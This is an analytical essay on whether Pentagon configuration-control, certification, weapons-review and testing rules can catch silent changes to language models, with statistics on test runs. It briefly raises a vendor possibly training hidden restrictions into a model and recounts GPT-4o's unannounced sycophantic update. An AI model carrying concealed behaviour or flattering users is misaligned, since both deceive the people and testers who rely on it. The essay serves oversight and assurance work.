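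### New models within 30 days

The Pentagon wants to replace models faster. In a January 9, 2026 memorandum titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, Hegseth called for the latest models to be available within 30 days of their public release and made this a "primary procurement criterion". He also listed testing and certification among the "blockers" that slow the department down.

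The 30-day target limits how long the Pentagon can take to deploy a new model after its release, so how often a model is replaced depends on how often its vendor releases a new one. If each of the three vendors on GenAI.mil released a new main model every four months, the portal would receive nine new models a year, and the Pentagon would have at most 30 days to install and evaluate each one. A six-week evaluation would miss the target even if it found a serious fault.

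Hegseth has a reason to hurry, because newer models are often more capable, and a department that takes a year to approve one may give its staff a tool that civilians have already stopped using. The target doesn't require secrecy. A model released to the public usually has a new name, so a careful administrator could announce the change.

But the target favors vendors that can update their models quickly, and a company that controls the servers can usually do so faster than one that must deliver files to a closed network. A buyer who ranks vendors by speed may therefore prefer the arrangement that makes silent changes easiest. The buyer could reduce this risk by requiring notice and a test period, but both take up part of the 30 days.

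The memorandum could also weaken a safeguard described in evidence in the California case. Anthropic said its models were safe to field partly because the Pentagon and cloud providers test every new version. If a vendor trained an unwanted restriction into a model, as the government feared, those tests would be the main chance to find it before the model was in use. The Pentagon has less protection against this if it shortens the tests to meet a delivery date.

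### How long replacements have taken

The public record contains few dates for updates to a model already on a military network, but it has dates for adding a new vendor's product and for removing one.

| Change | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target for the latest models | Public release | Available to the Pentagon | 30 days |
| ChatGPT joins GenAI.mil | OpenAI's contract, awarded in June 2025 | August 31, 2026 | About 14 months |
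| Ordered removal of Anthropic's products | Memorandum of March 5, 2026 | September 1, 2026 | 180 days |
| Classified work moves off Claude | Trump's order of February 27, 2026 | Expected by October 2026 | About 7 months |

ChatGPT's arrival doesn't prove that the Pentagon misses its target, because a new product may need contracts and security approvals that a later version can reuse. ChatGPT came to the portal almost nine months after Gemini, and for most of that time users had no approved alternative there from another vendor. The dates don't show how often Google replaced the model behind Gemini during those months. Someone who opened Gemini in December and again in August may have used two different models.

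The removal of Claude better shows how long a replacement takes when leaders insist on it. The department's chief information officer ordered all components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Lin's March 26 preliminary injunction blocked Trump's order and one of the designations, but it did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The removal could therefore continue throughout the litigation. In September, Vincent reported that the department was poised to finish moving all classified work off Claude by October, about a month after the original deadline.

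Installing another model's files may be simple, but the department also needed new suppliers for its classified networks. It signed agreements with eight companies only in May. Contractors had to rebuild products around other models. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members' workflows were in disarray and that members had no clear guidance on how to handle products Claude had contributed to.

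One difficulty was finding out which systems used Claude. The Pentagon could have examined its systems one by one and kept Claude where the risk was low. According to National Law Review, the D.C. Circuit accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over the delay, expense and uncertainty of such a review. Contractors have had a similar problem. Customers ask them to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products, but the ban's wording leaves it unclear whether it covers Claude inside a third-party tool used company-wide. A contractor that doesn't know whether a tool contains Claude can hardly know which version it contains or whether that version has changed.

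### Whether contracts require notice

A contract could require the vendor to announce changes to a model, even if the Pentagon cannot observe them. The clause that Hegseth's memorandum prescribes for every AI contract secures the Pentagon's right to "any lawful use" of a model, but it neither requires the vendor to announce changes nor limits how often the vendor can replace the model.

Under the federal rules on "unbiased" AI, which the Pentagon's October 2026 guidance applies to defense contracts, a reseller may have to disclose what it has added to another firm's model. This disclosure would help a staff write an accurate baseline, but it goes out of date at the next product update unless the contract also requires the vendor to renew it. It is unclear whether the GenAI.mil agreements include that requirement.

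A duty of notice would also have to apply to every company in the chain, because a reseller can't pass on notice of new weights if the developer hasn't told it about them. A Senate bill mentioned by The Vanguard USA would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report incidents, but a routine update is unlikely to count as an incident unless something goes wrong.

In the California case, the government's lawyers said the Pentagon feared a hidden alteration "regardless" of its contractual rights. That fear is reasonable if a vendor intends to deceive, since such a vendor would also ignore a duty to give notice. But most of the documented changes to commercial services had more ordinary causes. OpenAI made the GPT-4o update of April 2025 deliberately and chose not to announce it, so a notice clause would have covered it. Anthropic's faults later that year are a harder case, because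 the company knew it had changed its servers but didn't know that the changes had damaged the answers. If a notice clause had covered the serving stack as well as the weights, customers would have known when to repeat their tests.

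## Configuration control and certification rules applied to a language model

A notice that a model has changed is useful only if the people who receive it have a rule for what to do next. Armed forces have many such rules, but they wrote them for equipment and software whose parts an engineer can inspect. Some of the rules suit a language model well. For example, anyone who holds the model's files can record exactly which model a unit has. A unit can satisfy other rules without achieving their purpose, as when an inspector confirms that a model's file is unchanged even though its answers have got worse. A few rules require engineers to show that a change to one part didn't affect the rest, which they can't do for a language model.

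### Identifying, changing and auditing a component

The Pentagon's main guidance on configuration control is a 2020 handbook, MIL-HDBK-61B. It builds on the industry standard EIA-649, whose edition C came out in 2019. The handbook is advisory, so contractors must follow these procedures only where their contract requires it.

Identification means giving each item a unique identifier and listing everything that defines it. A unit that holds a language model's files can do this by recording fingerprints of the weights and software, along with the rest of the serving stack. If the model runs on another organization's servers, the unit can record only what the host reports.

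Engineers normally give a part a new number when it is no longer interchangeable with the old one in form, fit or function. The sorting tool's new model has the same form and fit, since it takes the same reports and returns the same two labels. Whether it has the same function depends on how the staff specified that function. If the specification requires agreement with officers on at least 94 percent of reports, the new model meets it and could keep the old number. But 40 of the 500 labels have changed, so a clerk who has learned where the old model goes wrong would not consider the two models interchangeable.

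A change proposal describes the change, lists the items it affects, and estimates its effect on performance, safety, training and cost. Reviewers then classify the change as major or minor, and minor changes usually get much less scrutiny. A vendor can describe how it trained a new model but can't reliably estimate the effect. For example, OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be subtle. A review board therefore has good reason to treat every new set of weights as a major change, even if nothing else in the system changes.

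The process also includes two audits. In a functional audit, auditors examine test records to see whether the item performs as specified. In a physical audit, they compare the item as built with its documents. Programs usually do the functional audit once for a design and rely on physical checks after that, because units built to the same drawings should perform alike.

A language model can pass a physical audit that establishes very little about how it behaves. Anthropic's 2025 faults, for example, occurred without any change to the weights. Only the functional audit examines behavior, so the program has to repeat it for every new model and probably for every substantial change to the serving stack.

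### Showing that a change left the rest alone

Airborne software has some of the strictest rules. DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011, is the usual basis for civil approval, and many military aircraft programs use it too. At the more critical levels, developers must trace each requirement down to lines of source code and each line back to a requirement. Testers measure which code their tests execute and investigate any code that the tests never ran.

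The code that runs a language model could meet much of this standard. It consists largely of instructions for multiplying large tables of numbers, and an engineer can trace each instruction to a requirement. But almost any prompt executes nearly all of that code, so testers could achieve close to full coverage with a handful of prompts and learn almost nothing about how the model behaves. The behavior comes from the weights, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement such as "mark reports of incoming fire urgent".

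Weights seem to fit better in another DO-178C category, the parameter data item, which is a file of values that changes what a program does without changing its code, such as a table of limits for a particular engine. Developers may verify the file separately from the program if they can verify all the behavior that results from its contents. An engineer can check each limit in an engine table against a permitted range, but nobody can state a range for any one of a model's billions of weights that would make the answers correct.

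The same difficulty undermines change-impact analysis, which aviation regulators expect when a developer modifies approved software. For example, an engineer corrects the function that converts feet to meters in a fire-control program with 400 functions. A search of the code shows that six other functions use its result. The engineer repeats the detailed tests for those seven functions and runs a shorter set on the whole program. The engineer can skip detailed tests of the other 393 functions because they never use the changed value, directly or indirectly.

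That kind of argument does not work for new weights. A computer can subtract the old weights from the new ones, but this produces billions of small numbers, and no known method turns them into a list of the answers that will change. The same weights help to process reports about trucks and reports about aircraft, so training meant to improve how the model handles one can affect how it handles the other. Researchers can link some patterns inside a model to particular behaviors, but not completely enough to rule out effects on other behaviors.

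Keeping changes small doesn't make their effects predictable. Anthropic added one readable line of word limits to Claude Code's system prompt, but nobody could have predicted its effect on quality by reading it.

Change-impact analysis still works at the interface between the model and the software around it. If the software in the sorting tool accepts only "urgent" or "routine" as the model's output, a new model can mislabel a report but can't delete it or send it to another unit. An engineer can show this by reading the surrounding code, without understanding the model's weights. The same analysis rules out far fewer failures when the model is an agent that can edit files and send messages.

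### How much control the software has

The Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, dates from 2012 and was amended in 2023. Engineers can't estimate the chance of a software failure from historical data, as they might for a pump, so under the standard they consider how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has. Together these determine the level of rigor, meaning the analysis and testing that the program has to complete. The table shows the requirements for software that could contribute to a death.

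| Control category | What the software does | Required work |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment with no chance for anyone to detect a fault and step in | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing |
| Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment but leaves time for an independent safeguard to act | The same |
| Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that somebody or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with independent backups | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design, plus in-depth safety testing |
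| Influential | Gives an operator safety-related information, but the operator need not act on it to prevent an accident | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing |
| No safety impact | Has no role in safety | None |

Engineers can do all the work required in the "influential" row for a language model. The top two rows also require code analysis, which covers the software that runs the model but not the behavior stored in its weights. The standard still allows a language model in those rows. If an acquisition program leaves out required work at the highest level, it must treat the remaining risk as high and needs a service's top acquisition official to accept that risk.

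A tool that ranks targets would probably belong in the third or fourth row. That classification assumes that people make the decision and have other information to use. Officers may well check each target when there are ten a day. At about 340 a day, the rate in the Iran war, the ranking has more influence than the category implies, even though neither the model nor its documents have changed. A program that reviews the category only after the software changes would miss this increase in influence.

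The standard is also about accidents, meaning unintended deaths, injuries and damage. Officers who strike the wrong building because of the tool's ranking still intended the strike, so a safety engineer may not have listed this among the tool's hazards.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons deal with changes more directly. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, applies to weapons that select and engage targets by themselves and to semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. After the initial operational tests, any further change requires appropriate testing to ensure that it hasn't degraded critical safety features. The 2012 edition called this regression testing. The current edition drops the term and requires the "best-available" methods for the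 same purpose. IDA, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, also expects the testing of autonomous systems to include ongoing regression tests.

Testers must identify any new operating states, which the directive defines broadly as variables or vectors that reflect the system's status. A "state transition matrix" describes the system's ability to move from one state to another. For example, a drone interceptor might have four states, which are safe, searching, tracking and engaging. Its matrix would have 16 cells, one for each pair of present and next states. The interceptor should be able to go from tracking to engaging, but not straight from searching to engaging. If an update makes that jump possible, one cell changes, and the Pentagon's director of operational testing may require new operational tests of the whole system.

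If the interceptor contains a language model, the matrix is useful as long as conventional software controls the states, because engineers can read the permitted transitions from the code, whatever text the model generates. But if an agent built on a language model chooses the next step, its state includes all the text so far. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 different texts of just ten tokens, so nobody can list the states or the transitions between them.

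Even a short matrix can fail to reveal a new model, because it covers what the system can do, not how often or how soon. Suppose the old model tracked an object for an average of 20 seconds before recommending an engagement, and the new one takes five. All 16 cells would stay the same, so testers would notice the difference only if they recorded timings and frequencies for both versions.

Most fully autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The exceptions include some weapons that defend bases and vehicles under an operator's supervision. A modified weapon needs new approvals if its algorithms "substantially differ" from the approved ones, enough to fall outside what the officials approved. The directive doesn't define "algorithm", so it is unclear whether retraining a model counts as changing its algorithms. A companion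 manual, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), defines an algorithm as a mathematical process that creates a model when run on data. By that definition, retraining could replace every weight in a model without changing the algorithm. This reading is presumably unintended, but program managers in a hurry could use it to avoid a review.

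Another requirement favors frequent change. Before fielding, tests must show that developers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. Developers can't patch a model's weights like ordinary code, but a weapons program could still meet the requirement by editing the system prompt, changing the surrounding software or reinstalling an older model. New weights may correct one behavior, but the program then has to test all the others again.

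The directive also requires monitoring to identify when a change in the weapon or its surroundings calls for more tests. It isn't clear how widely programs do this. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported on a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage.

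These provisions may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3. No new version appears to be public as of November.

### A test manual that excludes generative AI

The manual that defines "algorithm", DoD Manual 5000.101, took effect in December 2024. It applies to AI-enabled systems in general, including software that has nothing to do with weapons. Several of its requirements address problems that language models have:

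- Test plans must explain how changes in performance relate to earlier testing, and record how data and model versions have altered a component's inputs or outputs.
- Testers must consider what happens when engineers compress or convert a model to run on another platform.
- Test organizations must support ways of returning to an earlier version if a fielded system performs badly.
- Programs must set criteria for when a system needs new operational tests after fielding.

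However, the manual explicitly excludes generative AI, which includes language models, though there are plans to extend it when test procedures for these systems mature. The exclusion is consistent with *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, in which the Pentagon's developmental test office wrote that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components and that methods are still emerging.

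A program could apply the manual to a language model voluntarily, and much of it would work. Keeping version records and restoring the previous model are straightforward for anyone who holds the files. Other parts depend on a closer relationship with the developer. Testers need test cases that have nothing in common with the training data. Vendors of commercial models rarely reveal that data, so a staff would have to write new reports for testing and keep them secret. Under the manual, testers should also seek contractual access to training data and trained parameters. A vendor that regards its weights as its most valuable secret may allow a government host to run them but not allow testers to examine them.

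Differential testing, one recommended technique, compares the outputs of similar implementations and treats any inconsistency as a possible fault. It needs adjusting for language models because two runs of the same model can disagree without any fault. Testers first have to measure how often that happens.

The White House memorandum also ordered standard test methods for AI in national security, including methods for checking conformity and for keeping highly secure systems in service. Officials had to submit the methods for review by October 3, and the memorandum allows some to remain unpublished. If the methods cover language models, they could fill much of the gap in the manual.

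### Which rules a decision aid escapes

Neither the directive nor the manual covers a language model that ranks targets but is not part of a weapon system. The directive covers language models only in weapon systems, and the manual covers decision aids but does not cover language models.

| Rule | Does it cover a decision aid? | Does it cover a language model? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Only as part of a weapon system | Yes |
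| Manual 5000.101 | Yes, if the Pentagon buys it through its acquisition system | No |
| Legal review of weapons | Disputed | Yes |
| MIL-STD-882E | If the program applies the standard and identifies a hazard | Yes |
| DO-178C | Only in airborne software | Yes, though its code tracing doesn't reach the weights |
| Authorization to operate | Yes | Yes |

The directive's reach depends on what counts as a weapon system. The Department of Defense uses its dictionary's definition, which includes a weapon's related equipment. The directive also lists cuing potential targets and prioritizing selected targets among the functions of semi-autonomous weapons. A lawyer could therefore argue that a tool that ranks targets is part of the weapon system it supports. The narrower reading, which excludes such a tool, seems more natural because the directive covers those functions when a weapon system performs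 them. According to Lauren Kahn, Claude was not connected to any weapon. Even under the broader reading, the tool would count as semi-autonomous, so it would need testing after changes but not senior approval.

A week after the White House ordered the update, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked Hegseth how the new directive would prevent friendly fire involving autonomous weapons or targeting recommendations from decision aids. In July, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also called for an update, because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

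The distinction may become harder to maintain. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envision systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. A Pentagon official said the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. As long as that is true, the rules for autonomous weapons won't apply to most language models that help shape strikes.

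### Security approval and unapproved changes

An authorization to operate covers decision aids. Under a 2022 Pentagon instruction, DoDI 8510.01, an official grants the authorization after weighing a system's security risk. System owners must analyze the security impact of a change before making it, and a new version of an application can be a significant enough change to reopen the authorization. In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a faster successor to this process, with more automation and continuous monitoring.

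An administrator can do this analysis for a new language model, but reviewers look only for ways the change could expose data or let an intruder in. A new model on the same servers with the same permissions might pass quickly, even if it labels 8 percent of reports differently from the old one.

Since September 8, 2026, the Pentagon has required teams that use AI to write or test software to record the models and versions they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The record is part of the software's evidence package, much like a list of its components. The rule covers tools that help build software, not models inside fielded systems, but a similar record would have corrected the sorting tool's baseline.

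The White House memorandum comes closest to banning silent changes. It directs national security agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can "materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval" an AI system that US personnel depend on. This applies to decision aids as well as weapons. The "any lawful use" clause in Hegseth's January memorandum doesn't restrict changes.

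The provision still allows unexpected changes. The memorandum doesn't define "materially", and a vendor might sincerely consider an update immaterial, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Someone in the federal government may know about a change without the unit using the tool knowing. The restriction covers companies and adversaries but not the government's own administrators, who can replace a model or edit its system prompt.

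Another recent order has a similar weakness. On September 28, 2026, Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the fielding of counter-drone systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memorandum bars the services from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. The official announcement, reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, adds that approvals to operate tested systems should take days or weeks instead of months. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memorandum in November, according to Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

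The rule makes sense for a radar that another service has already reviewed. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the systems contain language models. If a system did contain one, a safety officer would have to show that a new model creates a new risk before repeating the review, but only repeating the tests could show that.

### When a new model needs a new legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, obliges states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules. A 2006 guide by the International Committee of the Red Cross extends the duty to existing weapons that a state modifies in a way that alters their function. The Department of Defense's directive likewise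 requires a legal review when a service intends to modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, although other directives govern the details.

Whether a new model changes a weapon's function depends on what the model is used for. If it only drafts maintenance reports, a lawyer has little to examine. If it helps to distinguish tanks from buses, the original review relied on evidence about how often it confuses them. Suppose a lawyer approved the weapon after a test in which the model mistook 2 of 1,000 civilian vehicles for military ones. A model with new weights was not part of that test, so the facts that supported the approval may no longer hold, even though the description of the weapon's function has not changed.

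New weights that can affect which target a weapon selects therefore require at least new tests. If the results are worse, or if the new model will work in conditions the earlier review didn't consider, the lawyer should repeat the review. Moving the model to other chips or rounding its weights to fewer bits would require a repeat review less often, but these changes can also change close decisions.

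Under the counter-drone memorandum, lawyers should generally finish a review within ten days of receiving the necessary information. That may be enough time to read a test report, but the testing has to be done beforehand.

Decision aids are harder to classify. "Means or method of warfare" is broad enough to include a tool that proposes targets for people to approve, but a government can argue that the tool only informs people, as a map does. The Pentagon's public statements point toward this view. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the department says responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself." That is reasonable as a rule about accountability, but an operator can judge a recommendation only with some idea of where the tool tends to go wrong, and a silent change makes that knowledge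 outdated.

### Older weapons software varied too

One objection is that weapons software was never fully deterministic, and certification didn't require it to be. A radar's repeated measurements of the same aircraft differ slightly. A program that runs several tasks at once may finish them in a different order each time, and a message may arrive a few milliseconds late. Armies have long specified accuracy in statistical terms, such as the radius within which half of all rounds should land.

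Even an unchanged file could behave differently from one day to the next. In February 1991, a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers, although a physical audit would have shown that the battery was running exactly the approved software. The US General Accounting Office found that the software converted its clock readings with a small rounding error that grew the longer the system ran. After about 100 hours, the error was a third of a second, enough to make the system look for the missile nearly 700 meters from the right place.

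The current rules also allow for variation. The Department of Defense's directive requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as intended and is meant to reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels. DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, required the same output for the same input only from certain software tools that developers use to build or check a program.

Engineers can reply that variation in older systems had limits they could specify and explain. A specification might allow a tracking error of ten meters, and anything larger counted as a fault. Within the working range, slightly noisier measurements usually produced a slightly larger error, so tests at both ends of the range supported conclusions about performance in between. A language model's answers "hostile" and "unknown" have no intermediate values between them, so a rounding difference far too small to matter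 in a tracking program can change the answer from one to the other.

Variation in older systems came mostly from outside the program. Investigators could usually replay recorded sensor data and get nearly the same result, which helped them tell a noisy sensor from faulty code. Replay was harder when software ran several tasks at once, so designers of critical systems often fixed the order and timing of the tasks. A language model's answer is harder to replay because it also depends on the server's caches and batches.

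In the Patriot failure, the software's behavior changed the longer it ran, which testing had missed and no file comparison could reveal. But once engineers understood the fault, they could calculate the error for any running time and correct the one calculation that caused it. When GPT-4o became sycophantic, OpenAI had no faulty line to correct, so it restored the old weights.

The objection is right that identical outputs are the wrong requirement. A buyer can set limits for a language model too, such as requiring the sorting tool to give the same report the same label in at least 99 of 100 runs. The program can then test whether the model meets those limits, but it can't show from the design that the next model will too. The objection therefore addresses the worry about randomness better than the worry about new versions.

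### Civil aviation starts with frozen models

Civil aviation has the same trouble tracing requirements to code and has begun with the easier case of models that finish learning before approval. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers these models in the second issue of its machine learning guidance, published in 2024, which excludes models that continue to learn in service. EASA proposed formal rules in November 2025. Two standards bodies, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, also started from the assumption that learning ends before approval when drafting a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324.

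Developers first define the conditions in which they will use the model, such as recognizing a runway in daylight above a minimum visibility. They trace requirements to the training and test data rather than to lines of code. They show that the data cover these conditions and measure how the model performs on examples it hasn't seen. After converting the trained model for the aircraft's computer, they verify it again, which can reveal problems in the serving stack that checking a fingerprint of the weights would not detect.

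Keeping the approved model on every aircraft until somebody approves another prevents silent changes. The model is still sensitive to unusual inputs, and developers limit this sensitivity by keeping its task narrow. A tool that sorts reports in a fixed format might have a task nearly as narrow, but a planning assistant that accepts any question does not.

The method also takes time because each new model requires new evidence. This makes Hegseth's 30-day target hard to meet, and if vendors keep releasing models every few months, a model could easily be approved only after its successor is out.

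## How much testing a variable component needs, and what each new version does to the evidence

How long it takes to approve a model depends largely on how many test runs approval requires. A language model may answer the same test case differently the next time, so testers have to estimate how often it fails. When a new version arrives, testers must decide how much of the old estimate still applies.

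### From one pass to a failure rate

Perhaps the worst mistake the headquarters' sorting tool could make is to mark a report of incoming fire as routine. If an officer tries one such report and the tool marks it "urgent", the officer learns only that the tool can get it right, because a tool that missed half of these reports would pass the same test half the time.

It is more useful to ask which failure rates the results make implausible. Let p be the chance that the tool fails on any one run. It succeeds with probability 1 − p, so it succeeds on n independent runs in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, testers rule out any value of p that would make such a clean series less than 5 percent likely. The borderline value satisfies

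(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so n is about 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the tool fails less than once in 1,000 runs, testers need about 3,000 runs without a failure. By the exact formula, a single pass rules out only failure rates above 95 percent, and ten passes in a row rule out rates above 26 percent.

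The following table adds the time an officer would need to check the answers at one minute each.

| Claimed failure rate | Runs needed without a failure | Checking time |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 hours |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 500 hours |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 50,000 hours |

A run counts toward these totals only if the failure in question could occur in it. If 20 of the headquarters' 500 archived reports describe incoming fire and the tool marks all 20 urgent, the staff can rule out only a miss rate above 14 percent, because the other 480 reports provide no evidence about this mistake. To reach 3,000 runs, the staff would have to collect or write many more reports of incoming fire.

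The test can also reject good tools. A tool that fails once in 2,000 runs has half the failure rate the standard allows, yet it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. Testers can allow one failure if they plan a longer series of about 4,700 runs. They have to decide this in advance, because a team that restarts the count after every failure will eventually get a series without failures from a bad tool.

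A tool that passes its tests may still fail often if enough people use it. If two million users each sent one request a week, a failure rate just under 1 in 1,000 would mean almost 2,000 failures a week.

### Failure rates too low to show by testing

In 1993, two papers explained why testers can't extend this method to the most demanding safety requirements. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight control computer with a required failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Such a computer would run for about ten billion hours on average, or more than a million years, before it failed. If engineers tested 10,000 copies side by side, the expected wait for the first failure would still be 114 years, and one failure is too few for a sound estimate.

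Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs and can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 32 years for a system with one input an hour and to 16 days for one with one input a month. Some decision aids resemble these systems more than they resemble a flight computer. A headquarters may receive a few hundred reports a day, and a server can process a year's worth overnight. But Butler and Finelli add that somebody also has to determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. I expect this to be the main limit on testing a language model that writes advice.

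Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean test record implies about the future. Suppose an observer has no earlier opinion about a program and sees it run for a time t₀ without failing. The probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is then

R = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is one half. The same reasoning applies approximately when counting runs instead of hours. If the sorting tool passes 3,000 tests and the headquarters then receives 30 reports of incoming fire a day, the tool has about an even chance of missing at least one within 100 days.

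An observer can reach a higher figure only by starting with a strong belief that the program is reliable. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure but will test for only a thousand. That person essentially has to believe the program has that chance before the test begins. For a bridge, well-understood theory and safety margins can support such a belief. Engineers can't justify it the same way for software, because a program that works on two similar inputs may fail on one between them.

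Regulators have responded by limiting or avoiding numerical claims about software reliability. In 1993, the guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate safeguards to achieve a lower failure rate. By the rule of three, demonstrating even that rate takes 30,000 runs without a failure. The DO-178 standard for airborne software set no numerical failure rate because the committee behind it did not trust any available method of estimating one.

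Nobody requires a failure rate as low as one in a billion from a tool that sorts reports. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because a simple and conservative design may leave its users exposed to the enemy. Testing can support a moderate claim about a decision aid's reliability, but not the claim that a model will practically never make a particular mistake. A unit that needs that assurance has to get it from something outside the model, such as a rule that sends every report containing the word "fire" to an officer.

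### Telling two versions apart

When a new version arrives, the staff may care less about its exact failure rate than about whether it is worse than the old one. Let p₁ and p₂ be the failure rates of the two versions. A standard formula gives the number of runs needed for each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level) to 5 percent. The value 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size (the power). For failure rates of 1 and 2 percent, the square is 7.84, the bracket is 0.0099 + 0.0196 = 0.0295, and the squared difference is 0.0001. Each version therefore needs about 2,300 runs.

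| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | About 200 |
| 5% | 10% | About 430 |
| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | About 23,500 |

In every row the new version fails twice as often as the old one, but detecting the change takes more reports when failures are rarer. A staff that ran only 500 reports through each version would have about a one-in-four chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1 to 2 percent. Otherwise, it would find no significant difference and might wrongly conclude that the update was safe.

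The staff can often compare two versions better by giving both the same reports and looking only at the answers that changed. The sorting tool's update corrected 25 errors and introduced 15. If the two versions were equally accurate, 40 changed labels would split at least that unevenly about 15 percent of the time. The staff therefore has weak evidence that the new model is better overall. It has much stronger evidence that the two models make different mistakes, provided the changes exceed the tool's normal variation between runs.

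### Tasks with many steps

An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes 20 steps without a mistake with probability 0.99^20, or 82 percent. To succeed on 99 percent of such tasks, it would have to make less than one mistake in about 2,000 steps. Showing that a single step is that reliable takes about 6,000 test runs without a mistake.

Testers can instead run the whole task. About 300 attempts without a failure support a failure rate below 1 percent, and at 20 steps each they contain the same 6,000 steps. Whole-task runs give better evidence because they include the effect of early steps on later ones, though they don't save computing. Testers also have only 300 final results to check, instead of 6,000 intermediate results for each kind of step.

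The 82 percent figure assumes that steps succeed or fail independently and that any mistake ruins the task. An agent may do better if it notices and repairs its mistakes. It may do worse if the steps get harder as its transcript gets longer, because testers who measured the 99 percent success rate on isolated steps would have missed this.

### What the formulas assume

All these calculations treat runs as independent draws from the situations in which the tool will be used, but repeated runs on one prompt are not independent draws of that kind. If inference is fully deterministic, 3,000 runs on the same report amount to one observation. With random sampling, they show how the tool handles that report but provide little evidence about how it handles others.

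One agent in the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4 percent of problems on average. If each attempt had been an independent draw at that rate, the agent would have solved only 0.5 percent of the problems five times out of five. It did so for 15.5 percent, because some problems were reliably easy for it and others reliably hard.

Statisticians correct for correlation between runs of the same prompt by calculating an effective number of runs. If testers run each prompt k times and the results for one prompt have a correlation of r, they divide the total by 1 + (k − 1)r. Suppose a staff runs 300 reports ten times each and finds a correlation of 0.5. Its 3,000 runs are equivalent to 3,000 / 5.5, or about 545, independent runs. If none fails, they support a failure rate below about 1 in 180. To estimate the failure rate in field use on a fixed budget, a staff should generally add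 new reports before it adds repetitions. It still needs some repetitions to learn how often the tool gives contradictory answers to the same report.

The reports used in testing must also resemble those in the field. Littlewood and Strigini say that any prediction from test data requires this, and stress that a program's reliability can vary considerably from one user to another. Testing the sorting tool only on full sentences would not have predicted its drop in accuracy on terse messages, however many runs were made.

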